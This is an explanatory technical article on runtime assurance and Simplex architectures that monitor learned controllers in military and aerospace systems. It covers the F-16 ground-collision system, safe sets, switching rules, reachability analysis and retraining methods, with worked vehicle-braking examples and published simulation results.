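# Runtime assurance and Simplex architectures as fallbacks for learned military autonomy

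## Why designers add a fallback to a learned controller

Runtime assurance means checking a controller's behaviour while a machine is running and overriding it when necessary to keep the machine within stated safety limits. Engineers use it when they want the performance of a controller they cannot fully verify, such as a neural network flying an aircraft. The best-known runtime assurance system, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), works with human pilots and takes the controls when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. The US Air Force added it to its F-16 fighters in autumn 2014.

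In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a hard turn over the Arizona desert. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) puts the turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity and over 400 knots, while The Aviationist's *Watch an F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System save an unconscious pilot* (2016) gives 8.4g. His F-16 went into a dive, in full afterburner according to *Point of recovery*, the U.S. Air Force's caption to the cockpit video, and fell from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. His instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed three times for him to recover. At about the third call, the jet's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the wings level and pulled up. The aircraft came out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground, which is little more than three seconds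 of flight at the dive's average rate of about 900 feet a second.

The F-16 incident involved three components that appear in nearly every system of this type. The primary controller, in this case the student, performs the task but has not been verified to the required standard. The monitor checks many times a second whether the primary controller may keep control. When the monitor intervenes, a simpler, trusted backup controller takes over. In the F-16, the backup was a fixed manoeuvre consisting of a roll and a pull. The monitor's function is the same when the primary controller is a neural network instead of a person.

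### Controllers, states and learned policies

A controller is anything that repeatedly turns information about a machine into commands for it. This information is the machine's state, the numbers that, together with future commands, determine what the machine does next. For a vehicle driving straight at a wall, the state is its distance from the wall (say 100 metres) and its speed (say 20 metres a second). The only command is how hard to brake or accelerate. For two aircraft in formation at the same altitude, Hobbs and colleagues need eight numbers, two for position and two for velocity for each aircraft.

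A policy is the rule that assigns a command to every state. In a conventional autopilot, an engineer writes the rule, and a second engineer can read and challenge it. In reinforcement learning, software tries commands over many runs, usually in simulation, receives a score for each run, and adjusts the policy to raise the score. The resulting learned policy is usually a neural network, a long list of numbers that nobody chose individually and from which nobody can read the rule. Learned policies are attractive because they can cope with tasks involving many interacting variables, where hand-written rules tend to do badly.

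### What testing and proof leave open

Before a learned controller flies near people, someone has to accept it as safe, and the terms used for this are easily confused. Verification is checking whether a system meets its written requirements, while validation is checking whether it meets its users' needs. A controller that always stops the vehicle ten metres short of a wall passes verification against a no-collision requirement, but fails validation if the vehicle was supposed to dock there. Assurance is justified confidence, based on evidence from development, that the system functions as intended. Certification is the determination that the system conforms to the standards for its class.

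In American civil aviation, a failure that would bring down an airliner must be "extremely improbable", which Hobbs and colleagues put at one occurrence in a billion flight hours. The US military certifies its aircraft against its own criteria, so this figure does not apply directly to a combat drone. But it shows why designers cannot demonstrate this level of safety by flying a controller and counting crashes. A hundred aircraft flying continuously would need more than 1,100 years to log a billion hours. Even a billion hours without such a failure would be weak evidence, because if failures came at random at exactly the permitted rate, there would still be a 37 per cent chance of seeing none. Simulation is faster, but it tests the controller against a model of the world, and someone must then show that the model is right. Each time engineers retrain the network, they arguably have to start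 counting hours again.

Testing the possible states one by one becomes impractical as the number of variables grows. Ten values each of distance and speed give 100 test cases for the vehicle. Ten values of each of the eight numbers for the two aircraft give 100 million, even without varying the wind or sensor quality. If the controller is a smooth hand-written rule, an engineer can argue that it will behave between two test points much as it does at them. That argument is weaker for a neural network, because a small change in the input can produce a large change in the output.

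A formal proof could cover every case at once, but proofs are hard to produce for large networks. In many networks, each unit either passes a signal on or blocks it, and each combination of passing and blocking units makes the network a different formula. A network with 300 such units allows 2^300 combinations. Verification tools can discard most of these without examining them, and researchers have had success with small networks. But the designer also wants a proof that covers the aircraft's response. Each command changes the aircraft's state, which then goes back into the network, and the proof has to cover this loop for as long as the aircraft flies. Hobbs and colleagues judged in 2022 that the complexity and changing nature of learned controllers often rule out a rigorous guarantee.

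The designer therefore gives up on proving the primary controller safe and verifies a simpler fallback instead. Mathematically, the fallback is a function that takes the current state, *x*, and the primary controller's desired command, *u*_des, and returns the command that the machine will carry out, *u*_act. It must keep the state within the safety limits and, subject to that, keep *u*_act as close to *u*_des as possible. Because the function takes no input about how the primary controller arrived at its command, verifying it gets no harder as the network grows, and engineers need not repeat the verification when they retrain the network. Castrejon, in *AFRL researcher impacts community with runtime assurance*, reports that Kerianne Hobbs, who works on safe autonomy at the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), took this approach after years of seeing how engineers verify very complex systems,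 and that she called an autonomous system built on AI "pretty much the ultimate challenge".

### From factory upgrades to unmanned aircraft

The idea of a fallback predates the learned controllers it is now used with. Lui Sha, Danbing Seto, Bruce Krogh and others developed the Simplex architecture at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s. Simplex is the form of runtime assurance that switches outright from the primary to the backup controller. They designed it so that the software of a running system could be changed without breaking the system. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a factory whose research department had found a way to improve yield and quality and had demonstrated it on a pilot plant. The line manager refused to adopt it because the technician who wrote the control programs had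 left and the last attempt to modify them had brought the whole process down.

The standard protection at the time was to run copies of one program on several computers and use the majority result. This guards against a broken computer but not against a mistake in the program, because every copy contains it. It also makes upgrading nearly impossible. If the new version runs on a minority of the computers, the old version outvotes it, and if it runs on the majority, a bug takes down the system. Sha and colleagues solved this by letting the controllers differ, provided that each satisfied the same requirements. The other computers then check whether the plant is staying within its limits under the new controller, and remove that controller if it is not.

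Simplex's developers demonstrated the fallback on an inverted pendulum, a rod that topples unless a controller keeps correcting it. They invited audiences to rewrite the control software as it ran and add any bugs they liked. They reported that the changes could improve the control but not degrade it. Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998), in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, applied the method to thin-film deposition in semiconductor manufacturing. Both demonstrations tested protection against faulty software, on equipment whose physics the designers knew well.

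Sha summarized the principle in the title of a 2001 paper, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw (2008) describes it as combining two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, illustrates it with a slow sorting program that someone has proved correct and a fast one that nobody can verify. The fast program runs first, under a time limit, and can only rearrange the items, not add, alter or delete them. If it finishes in time, the system checks that the list is in order, which is far easier than sorting it. If the fast program is late or wrong, the system uses the slow one. The answer is therefore always correct, and it usually arrives sooner than it would from the slow program alone.

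An aircraft needs a different check, because nobody can inspect one movement of the elevator and tell whether it is correct. But it may be possible to work out which state the command would lead to, and whether the simple controller could still control the aircraft safely from there. If so, the monitor allows the command without establishing that it is correct; otherwise, the monitor rejects it. For the vehicle approaching its wall, this means the primary controller can command any acceleration up to the last moment at which the brakes can still stop the vehicle.

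AFRL took up the idea for aircraft in a three-year programme with Barron Associates, a Virginia engineering firm. The motive, according to the team's poster, which the Air Force cleared for release in 2014, was that existing methods of verification and validation could not reach the certification levels required for highly complex autonomous systems. The engineers started from Simplex but allowed for several recovery actions instead of one. They were planning for mixed groups of unmanned aircraft on reconnaissance, some with wings that change shape in flight. Each aircraft would have unverified software at every level, from flight control, which keeps it flying as commanded, to mission autonomy, which decides where it goes and what it does there. Each level would get its own monitor and backup. The team's poster describes the result as "highly complex", which is a reason for caution because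 the case for Simplex rests on the fallback being much simpler than what it guards.

### Recovering, or finishing the job

A backup controller can be a recovery controller or a reversionary controller. A recovery controller, such as Auto GCAS, acts in an emergency and returns control to the primary controller as soon as it can. Auto GCAS cannot navigate or land, and does not need to. A reversionary controller takes over when the primary controller misbehaves and completes the rest of the task in a simpler way, giving up performance for assurance. The Boeing 777, as Sha describes it, is close to this pattern. Its normal controller is new and sophisticated, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the older Boeing 747 that had been in use for more than 25 years. The normal controller should fly the aircraft only in conditions where the secondary controller could also fly it, so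 that the secondary controller remains useful.

Hobbs and colleagues concentrate on recovery controllers, which hand control back to the primary controller. This is riskier when the primary controller is learned than when it is a pilot. A pilot who has recovered from a blackout will probably not dive at the ground again, but a network that has just done so resumes with the same policy in much the same situation, and may repeat the dive. A reversionary controller prevents this repetition, but somebody has to build and verify a second controller that can finish the mission or at least fly home. This is unlikely to be easy, since there would otherwise be little reason to use a network.

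### When not to use it

Hobbs and colleagues say that some systems should not use runtime assurance. If a simple controller meets the requirements, the designer should use that instead. Runtime assurance is also unnecessary where ordinary simulation and testing give adequate confidence, or where engineers can verify the primary controller exhaustively. It may be unnecessary too if neither safety nor the mission depends on the system. A fallback costs money, needs its own certification evidence, adds parts that can fail, and gives an attacker more software to target. This leaves critical functions that only a complex or learned controller can perform and that conventional methods cannot certify. Even for these, Hobbs and colleagues intend the fallback to add to some existing confidence in the primary controller, not to compensate for a network that nobody trusts at all.

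A properly assured fallback is meant to keep the whole system safe for all time, whatever the primary controller does. That guarantee is a theorem about a mathematical model of the machine, and it lapses when the real machine departs far enough from the model. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha note in *RSimplex* that a physical failure can change how the machine responds to commands, so a fallback designed for the intact machine may no longer work. Sha also sets conditions for the computer. Faults in the unverified software must be unable to corrupt the trusted part, which must run on time and function correctly despite every fault the designers have assumed. In a demonstration, an audience with a keyboard could not topple a pendulum protected by a fallback, but a combat aircraft faces damage, deception and situations that nobody modelled, so it is less clear when the guarantee would hold there.

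## How the monitor decides when to take control

A monitor has to switch to the backup controller while the backup can still prevent an accident, and it is often too late by the time the machine reaches a safety limit. For example, if a vehicle is moving fast one metre from a wall, no brake will stop it in time. The monitor therefore has to check whether the backup could keep the machine within its limits from now on, not just whether the machine is within them now.

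### Constraint set and safe set

The constraint set contains every state that breaks no stated safety limit at that moment. Hobbs and colleagues write each limit as a quantity that must not fall below zero. For two aircraft that have to stay at least 30 metres apart, the quantity is the distance between them minus 30. For the vehicle, it is the distance to the wall. The constraint set is easy to write down, but it includes states from which the system can no longer avoid breaking a limit. A wingman slightly more than 30 metres from his leader has broken no limit yet, but he may be closing too fast to turn, climb or descend out of the way.

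The safe set contains only the states in the constraint set from which an available control law can keep the system within the constraint set indefinitely. The safe set is invariant, meaning that a system that starts inside it stays inside it under that control law. It therefore depends on the controller as well as on the limits. For example, if the brakes wear out on a vehicle driving toward a wall, its safe set shrinks even though the wall has not moved. The largest safe set that the system's actuators allow is called the viability kernel. From any state outside it, no controller can keep the system within the constraint set indefinitely.

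For the vehicle, the safe set follows from school physics. Let *d* be the distance to the wall, *v* the speed towards it and *a* the maximum braking. Under full braking the vehicle stops after *v*/*a* seconds. Its speed falls steadily from *v* to zero, so its average speed is *v*/2, and it covers *v*²/2*a* before stopping. The state is safe if this is no more than *d*, that is, if

*v*² ≤ 2*ad*.

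Nothing stops the vehicle sooner than full braking, so this condition describes the viability kernel exactly.

### The last safe moment

Suppose the vehicle is 200 metres from the wall and approaching at 60 metres a second, with brakes that can slow it by 10 metres a second every second. It needs 180 metres to stop, so it is safe with 20 metres to spare. The primary controller now commands continuous full acceleration, at the same rate as the braking. The monitor checks every 0.1 seconds.

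| | Speed (m/s) | Distance to wall (m) | Stopping distance (m) | Margin (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 60 | 200 | 180 | 20 |
| After one cycle | 61 | 193.95 | 186.05 | 7.9 |
| After two cycles | 62 | 187.8 | 192.2 | −4.4 |

Each cycle of acceleration reduces the margin because it brings the vehicle closer to the wall and increases its stopping distance. The monitor can allow the first cycle but must refuse the second. If it allowed the second, the vehicle would hit the wall about five seconds later at about 9 metres a second, even with full braking from then on. When the collision became inevitable, the vehicle would still have been nearly 188 metres from the wall and within every stated limit.

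### The switching rule

In each cycle of the Simplex algorithm that Hobbs and colleagues give, the monitor passes on the primary controller's command only if the state one cycle later would be in the safe set. Otherwise it sends the backup controller's command. Testing the next state is important because a monitor that tested only the current one would allow the second cycle of acceleration, since the vehicle is still safe at 61 metres a second.

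A short proof shows that this rule keeps the machine in the safe set. Suppose the machine starts a cycle in the set. The monitor passes the primary controller's command only if it has checked that the next state is also in the set. Otherwise it uses the backup, which never takes the machine out of the set. The machine therefore starts the next cycle in the safe set, and the same argument applies again. A safety filter, which corrects the primary controller's command instead of replacing it, also relies on a safe set. The switching rule has changed little since the 1990s, and *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda for controllers that combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning, adopts it unchanged.

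The difficult part is determining the safe set. Designers can work it out beforehand (explicit monitoring), or the monitor can check individual states during operation by simulating the backup (implicit monitoring).

### Working out the safe set beforehand

An explicit monitor stores the safe set as a formula. For the approaching vehicle, the formula is *h* = 2*ad* − *v*², and the state is safe while *h* is at least zero. In the example, *h* goes from 400 to 158 and then to −88. An engineer can confirm that the backup keeps the vehicle inside the safe set by checking only the boundary, where *h* is zero. If *h* never decreases there under the backup's control, the vehicle cannot cross the boundary (Nagumo's theorem, which holds under some technical conditions). Under full braking, 2*ad* and *v*² both fall at the rate 2*av*, so *h* stays constant and the vehicle does not cross. Designers usually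 add a buffer, so that the backup takes over when *h* drops to a small positive number instead of zero.

Few machines have such a formula. A common substitute is a Lyapunov function, a quantity that keeps falling under a given controller, much as a pendulum's energy falls through friction. The states where this quantity is below a chosen level form an invariant set, because the quantity cannot rise back to that level. The designer chooses a level low enough for the whole set to fit inside the constraint set. Hobbs and colleagues do this for a damped spring whose position and speed must each stay between −1 and 1. Their set is an ellipse that covers about 69 per cent of the permitted square. The backup could also keep the spring within its limits from some states outside the ellipse, but the monitor would treat those states as unsafe and intervene unnecessarily. A barrier certificate is less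 demanding, because its quantity may rise as long as it can never cross the value that marks the boundary. If the equations of motion are polynomials, software can search for either kind of function, though the search requires a moderate to high amount of computation.

Reachability analysis instead works backwards from the failures. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, describe the standard version, Hamilton–Jacobi reachability. It gives each state *x* a value *V*(*x*), which is the smallest margin the machine will ever have if the best possible controller takes over now. If *m*(*x*) is the margin at this moment and *f*(*x*, *u*) is the next state under command *u*, then

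*V*(*x*) = min{*m*(*x*), max over *u* of *V*(*f*(*x*, *u*))}.

A state's value is the lower of its margin now and the best value obtainable one step later. A vehicle moving at 62 metres a second, 187.8 metres from the wall, has a margin of 187.8 metres but a value of −4.4, because even with the best braking it would travel 4.4 metres too far. *V* is traditionally calculated on a grid of states, so the computation required grows exponentially with the number of variables, as it does for exhaustive testing.

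### Simulating the backup instead

An implicit monitor checks each command by simulation, without an explicit description of the safe set. In each cycle, it predicts the state the primary controller's command would lead to and simulates the backup manoeuvre from there. It passes the command on only if the simulated machine breaks no limit on the way and finishes in the backup set, a small set of states known to be safe indefinitely under the backup controller. This set is much easier to find than the whole safe set. For a ground vehicle, it can be all positions at rest short of the wall. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop, so its backup set might be loiter circles in clear air. For a spacecraft, it might be safe orbits.

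In the example, the monitor simulates braking from 61 metres a second and finds that the vehicle stops after 6.1 seconds, 7.9 metres short of the wall, so it allows the first cycle of acceleration. It rejects the next one because, in a simulation from 62 metres a second, the vehicle hits the wall after about 5.3 seconds. A simulation of a few seconds can guarantee safety for all time only because it must end in the backup set. A monitor that simulated just five seconds of braking and checked for collisions would find the vehicle 2.8 metres from the wall, moving at 12 metres a second and still within its limits, and would allow the command that makes the crash unavoidable.

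Hobbs and colleagues ran both kinds of monitor on a simulated vehicle of this type, with a primary controller that always accelerated towards the obstacle. The two behaved almost identically, as one would expect where an exact formula exists. On more complicated machines, they have different drawbacks. An explicit monitor does little computation in flight, but computing its safe set beforehand may be impossible for a machine with many variables, and methods that do scale tend to give a set much smaller than the true one. If the surroundings or the machine change, someone has to compute the set again. An implicit monitor, such as the F-16's Auto GCAS, only needs new numbers for its simulation, which suits an aircraft crossing varied terrain. But it has to finish the simulation in every cycle, and its forecast becomes less accurate the further ahead it looks. It also checks the simulated path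 only at separate points, so the path could in principle break a limit between two of them unless the designer spaces them closely or adds a buffer.

A monitor can combine the two approaches. A larger precomputed backup set takes less time to reach, so the monitor can simulate a shorter manoeuvre. Hobbs and colleagues expect designers to rely more on simulation as machines become more complex.

### Allowing for wind and worn brakes

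The check described so far relies on the machine moving exactly as its model predicts, which no real machine does. Designers can allow for the difference by adding a disturbance to the model, such as wind or uneven braking, and bounding its size. The monitor then has to check every path the machine might take under the backup. The reachable set at a given time contains every state the machine could be in at that time, for any disturbance within the bounds. The monitor passes a command on only if these reachable sets stay inside the constraint set and the last one lies inside the backup set. The backup set must also be one that no disturbance within the bounds can push the machine out of.

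Suppose the vehicle's brakes can slow it by between 9 and 10 m/s². The monitor must use the lower figure. At that rate, stopping from 60 m/s takes 200 metres, the full distance available, so the monitor must block even the first cycle of acceleration.

Calculating a reachable set exactly is usually hard, but the monitor can use a set that is too large, since the only harm is that it may intervene sooner than it needs to. For many systems, Hobbs and colleagues show how to enclose the reachable states in a box by running one simulation of an artificial system with twice as many variables. For the two aircraft, that system has 16 variables instead of eight, which a computer can handle in flight. The designer's choice of bounds matters more than the method. Generous bounds cause nuisance activations, which are interventions that come earlier than necessary or when there is no danger, but the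 proof does not cover gusts stronger than the bounds allow.

### Returning control

After taking control, the monitor must also decide when to return it. An unlatched monitor returns control as soon as the primary controller's command passes the test again. A latched monitor keeps the backup in control until a separate release condition is met, such as the machine reaching a particular state or a human operator approving the return. Auto GCAS is latched and holds its manoeuvre until the aircraft is on a collision-free course.

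In the running example, full braking keeps the margin at 7.9 metres. If the primary controller keeps commanding full acceleration, an unlatched monitor brakes until the vehicle has slowed to 39 metres a second, when one cycle of acceleration uses up exactly 7.9 metres of margin. The monitor allows that cycle, then brakes again with no margin left, and the vehicle comes to rest against the wall. A latched monitor that held the brakes until the vehicle stopped would leave it 7.9 metres short of the wall. Both outcomes satisfy the theorem, but most engineers would prefer the latched one.

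Unlatched monitors can also switch back and forth rapidly. This chatter wears out actuators and can interrupt other equipment on board. It can even destabilise a machine that would be stable under either controller alone. *Regret-Guaranteed Safe Switching* (2026) describes an algorithm that deals with this by calculating a minimum time between switches. At the start of each period, the algorithm selects a learned controller if it can certify one from the data collected so far, and otherwise selects a known stabilising fallback. It keeps that choice until the period ends.

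### Intervening less often

A monitor could be safe by never letting the primary controller act, so designers want a rule that is safe but also intervenes little. One popular rule simulates the primary controller instead of the backup, and switches only if the primary is about to break a limit. Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023), in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this rule is not safe. With a two-second look-ahead, the vehicle's monitor would not switch until the vehicle was 148.8 metres from the wall and travelling at 68 metres a second, when it would need 231.2 metres to stop. Looking further ahead helps in this case, but Miller and colleagues show that for any fixed look-ahead, there are machines for which breaking a limit becomes unavoidable before the monitor can predict it.

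They also prove that switching is safe if the monitor keeps the machine in what they call the recoverable set, which is the safe set under the backup controller. But this rule can be more cautious than necessary. For example, it keeps an aircraft out of a canyon whose walls are too high for the backup controller to climb out, even if the primary controller would always fly through safely.

To find a less cautious rule, Miller and colleagues use reinforcement learning. The learner chooses between the two controllers at each step, and earns a reward for each step in which the primary controller flies. It also receives a penalty for each step spent in an unsafe state. The question is how large the penalty should be. Let *r* be the largest reward for one step, *γ* the discount factor (a number slightly below one that makes later rewards count for less), and *n* the number of possible states.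 The most that any rule can earn over all time is *r*/(1 − *γ*). Miller and colleagues set the penalty at

*r* / (*γⁿ*(1 − *γ*)).

A fixed rule that ever reaches an unsafe state does so in fewer than *n* steps, because otherwise it would revisit a state and repeat the same loop forever. Even after discounting, the penalty then exceeds everything the rule could have earned, so the rule's total reward is negative. So if the best rule has a total of zero or more, it is safe, and no other safe rule uses the primary controller more. The experiments used the length of a run in place of *n*. With a discount factor of 0.995, a reward of 1 per step and runs of 400 steps, the penalty is nearly 1,500.

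They compared the learned rule with one that computes reachable sets, using 100 randomised simulations of each of five tasks. The table gives the percentage of time the primary controller was in control.

| Simulated task | Learned rule | Reachability rule |
|---|---|---|
| Car following another car | 65.3 | 19.5 |
| Vehicle following a turning leader | 56.6 | 7.4 |
| The same, with an obstacle | 52.5 | 77.9 |
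| Aircraft following a leader among obstacles | 89.0 | 48.1 |
| Four followers behind one leader | 46.8 | 53.8 |

Neither rule let the system break a safety limit in these runs. The learned rule let the primary controller do more in three tasks and less in two, a shortfall Miller and colleagues attribute to imperfect training. With four followers, the learned rule took about 6 milliseconds per decision, while the reachability rule took 876, far too long for a 100-millisecond cycle.

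The results are weaker evidence than the theorem might suggest, because the theorem is about the best possible rule and training only approximates it. With no failures in 100 runs, the true failure rate could still be about 3 per cent. The comparison also favours the learned rule. In four of the five tasks, the reachability rule looked ahead along the primary controller's path, which Miller and colleagues had themselves shown to be unsafe in principle. They used the recoverable set only for the fifth task, the car. Even there, the reachability rule broke the limit from one of three starting positions in a separate test. A start outside the recoverable set would explain this, but they do not say whether that was the cause.

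A more basic problem is that the learned rule depends on one particular primary controller. It intervenes less because it has learned what that controller will do next, and it can let the aircraft into the canyon only by relying on that controller to fly out. If engineers retrain the primary controller, they would also have to retrain and recheck the switching rule. Avoiding this was one of the main reasons for using a fallback.

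Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning*, tried to learn a switching rule simple enough for people to inspect. They used a simulated six-rotor drone flying a planned route inside a box of permitted airspace, in winds that blew it out about a quarter of the time. The backup turned off the rotors and opened a parachute, so the monitor could switch only once. The simulator tracked more than 250 variables, but the rule used only the drone's distances to the edges of the box, its velocity, two components of the wind, and whether the parachute was already open. The rule computed a weighted sum of these inputs for continuing and another for opening the parachute, using learned weights, and chose the option with the higher total. Training penalised leaving the box more heavily than opening the parachute.

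Training was difficult because opening the parachute ends the flight. Reinforcement learning normally tries random actions, and with even a 1 per cent chance of opening the parachute at each step, fewer than one flight in a hundred would last 500 steps. In the first attempts, the drone opened its parachute on every flight. Lazarus and colleagues solved this by starting with flights controlled by a simple rule, which opened the parachute at a fixed distance from the edge. The trained rule then consistently kept the drone in the box more often than the simple one did for the same number of parachute openings.

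However, a fixed distance is a weak baseline because it ignores speed. It is like making the vehicle brake 180 metres from the wall even at 20 metres a second, when it needs only 20 metres to stop. The simulated parachute slowed only the drone's vertical motion, while a real one drifts with the wind and could carry the drone out of the box. The method did better in simulations of one simple mission, but it was not proven safe.

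More recent work tries to attach a guarantee to what the monitor has learned. Tabbara and colleagues train a neural network to estimate the reachability value *V*, which avoids the enormous grid. To measure how much the network overestimates safety, they simulate the learned backup from a sample of states. If 95 per cent of the overestimates are below 3 metres, for example, the monitor subtracts roughly 3 metres from every later estimate and switches when the result falls to zero. This method, conformal prediction, works with any network, but its guarantee is only a probability. It also assumes that the states met in operation resemble those in the sample. Tabbara and colleagues acknowledge that the new switching rule can break this assumption by changing which states the machine visits, so they add a second calibration on complete runs under the final rule. This accounts for the shift that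 the monitor causes, but not for one caused by an enemy or unfamiliar terrain.

### The guarantee and its five premises

For a monitor that knows the safe set, the guarantee is stronger than a probability. If the machine starts in the safe set, it will stay within its stated limits for all future time, whatever the primary controller commands. This depends on five premises:

- The state estimate, which is the system's own calculation of its position, speed, attitude and surroundings, is accurate. If the vehicle's sensor reads 10 metres too far, the monitor allows the first cycle of acceleration, and the vehicle can no longer stop in time.
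- The model of motion holds, including the stated bounds on disturbances.
- The backup controller works and is reachable. The brakes must respond, and the monitor must call on them from a state in which they are still sufficient.
- The limits cover the harm that matters. A monitor that knows only about the wall will not protect a pedestrian standing in front of it.
- The monitor runs correctly and in time, and the primary controller cannot bypass it. In the example, one missed check is enough to cause a collision.

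In a draft paper, *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) find that such a guarantee may not be independent of the primary controller if the monitor judges commands one at a time with a test that is sometimes wrong. Suppose the test wrongly passes 5 per cent of unsafe commands, and the primary controller can propose another command after each refusal. If the errors are independent, ten unsafe proposals give a 40 per cent chance that at least one gets through, and fifty give a 92 per cent chance. This can happen without a hostile controller, because many planners routinely try again when a proposal fails. The remedy is for the monitor to work out the whole set of permitted commands and control the chance that the set contains any unsafe command. The ordinary Simplex rule avoids this problem when its premises hold, because it then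 passes no unsafe commands.

Wan and colleagues also show that the chance of breaking a limit during a mission is at most the sum of the chances of error at each check, plus the chance that the design-time proof about the backup is wrong. A monitor that checks ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. For this sum to guarantee a risk below one in a thousand for that hour, the average chance of error at each check must be below about three in a hundred million. A learned monitor that is right 95 per cent of the time makes an error on one check in twenty.

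None of the five premises depends on why the primary controller makes a mistake. A network may command full acceleration because its camera shows something absent from its training data, because its training rewarded speed, or because someone has tampered with it. In each case, the monitor calculates the same next state and refuses the command at the same moment. The monitor therefore protects against the network's mistakes on unfamiliar inputs, as long as the premises hold. But an unfamiliar situation can also make a premise fail. For example, fog that obscures the network's camera view can also spoil the distance measurement that the monitor uses.

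## What the backup does: replacing or correcting commands

When the monitor rejects a command, a Simplex architecture sends the backup controller's command instead, while a safety filter sends the permitted command closest to the one the primary controller issued. Replacement is simpler to build and to prove safe, but correction produces smoother motion.

### Designing a backup

Designers first choose the backup set, such as rest for a ground vehicle or hovering aircraft, a loiter circle for a fixed-wing aircraft or a safe orbit for a spacecraft. They then design a controller that reaches it. In *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking*, Dunlap, Hibbard and colleagues (2021) simulated one spacecraft approaching another to dock. With its engines off, the approaching craft can follow certain ellipses around its target indefinitely, taking about 100 minutes per lap.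 The backup controller steers the craft to the nearest point on one of these "parking orbits" and then follows that orbit.

A backup must also keep the machine in the backup set once it gets there. If that set contains only states of rest, a gust that moves a hovering drone pushes it out of the set. Hobbs and colleagues therefore recommend a backup controller that returns the machine to the set, or a larger set that leaves room for small disturbances.

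Some machines cannot undo a mistake. *Neural Simplex Architecture*, by Phan, Grosu and colleagues, simulates an artificial pancreas, which gives insulin to people with diabetes. Too much insulin lowers blood sugar dangerously, and the device cannot remove insulin it has already delivered. Its backup can only turn off the pump, so the monitor has to block an excessive dose before the pump delivers it.

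### Why designers prefer a few preset manoeuvres

Many designers give the backup one or a few preset manoeuvres instead of having it calculate the best escape from each situation. The F-16's Auto GCAS has only its roll and 5g pull, while Auto ACAS, a related system for avoiding other aircraft, chooses among nine manoeuvres. Engineers can verify a preset manoeuvre before flight, and the monitor needs little computing power to simulate it. Computing power is limited on aircraft because size, weight, electrical power and vibration restrict the choice of computer, and a new system may have to work on old hardware. Hobbs and colleagues add that people trust a manoeuvre more if it is easy to understand and matches their training.

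The drawback is a smaller safe set. Suppose the vehicle in the running example is approaching a post instead of a wall, and can also swerve with a sideways acceleration of 10 m/s². In one second it moves 5 metres to the side and about 60 metres forward. If that clears the post and the ground beyond is open, a monitor that can command a swerve need not intervene until the vehicle is about 60 metres away, whereas one that can only brake has to intervene at 180 metres.

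With several manoeuvres available, the monitor can wait until only one still works before using it, which reduces nuisance activations. But each extra manoeuvre needs its own verification, and the monitor has to simulate it in flight.

### Neural Simplex: retraining after an override

Phan and colleagues developed Neural Simplex to stop a network from repeating its mistake after an override. It retrains the network while the backup is in control.

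The monitor applies the usual switching rule to the machine's state and the network's proposed command. After an override, the network keeps proposing commands, but the machine does not execute them. Software simulates one step of each proposal and scores the result, with a large penalty for any command the monitor would reject. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the network to raise its score.

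The monitor returns control to the learned controller when the machine is well inside the safe set, or when a simulation of the retrained network shows that the monitor would not have to override it again soon. Phan and colleagues used the first rule for a small simulated rover that had to reach a target among 12 obstacles. The backup controller stops the rover, turns it to a clear heading and drives it away. At the top speed of 0.8 metres a second, the monitor intervenes if the next step would bring the rover within 0.41 metres of an obstacle. It returns control only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away, and the gap between these distances prevents rapid switching between the two controllers.

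The monitor intervened in 456 of the rover's 10,000 runs, which allowed about 71,000 updates to the network. Phan and colleagues then tested the network by itself from 1,000 starting positions.

| Outcome of 1,000 runs | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed a command the monitor would refuse | 100 | 8 |
| Ran out of time | 35 | 22 |
| Reached the target | 865 | 970 |

These 71,000 updates helped more than extending the original training by three million steps, probably because they concentrated on places where the network was making mistakes. But the obstacles were in the same positions during training and testing, so the table provides little evidence of how the network would perform on unfamiliar terrain. The network also still needed its fallback in almost 1 per cent of runs.

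Another drawback of retraining during a mission is that the aircraft lands with a different network from the one engineers tested before take-off. The safety guarantee still holds because it never depended on the network, but earlier evidence of how well the network performs its mission becomes less relevant.

### Black-Box Simplex: checking the backup in flight

Neural Simplex still needs a backup that someone has proved safe. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, replace this proof with a check during operation. Each cycle has four steps:

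1. The primary controller proposes one command.
2. The backup controller proposes a whole sequence of commands that begins with it.
3. The monitor simulates the sequence. It accepts the sequence only if the machine breaks no limit and ends in a state where repeating the last command keeps it safe forever.
4. If the monitor accepts, the machine carries out the first command and the monitor stores the rest. If the monitor rejects the sequence or runs out of time, the machine carries out the next command from the sequence already in storage.

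In the running example, the primary controller commands full acceleration. The backup proposes one cycle of acceleration, 6.1 seconds of braking and then standing still. The monitor accepts this sequence because it is safe. In the next cycle, no sequence that begins with full acceleration is safe, so the monitor rejects the backup's proposal and the vehicle starts the stored braking sequence.

Suppose a bug makes the backup propose only three seconds of braking in the first cycle. The monitor rejects this sequence too, and the vehicle follows the one stored earlier. The monitor replaces the stored sequence only with another that it has found to be safe. A faulty backup can therefore cause unnecessary interventions but not a collision, as long as the first stored sequence is safe, the monitor is correct and the model of the machine is accurate.

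Mehmood and colleagues tested the method on simulated groups of F-16s. The aircraft started evenly spaced around a circle, pointing at the centre, at 1,000 feet and 807 feet a second. The primary controller was an autopilot that sent each aircraft straight across, so they would collide in the middle. The backup consisted of neural networks that approximate ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. For each pair of aircraft, the networks output either no change or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

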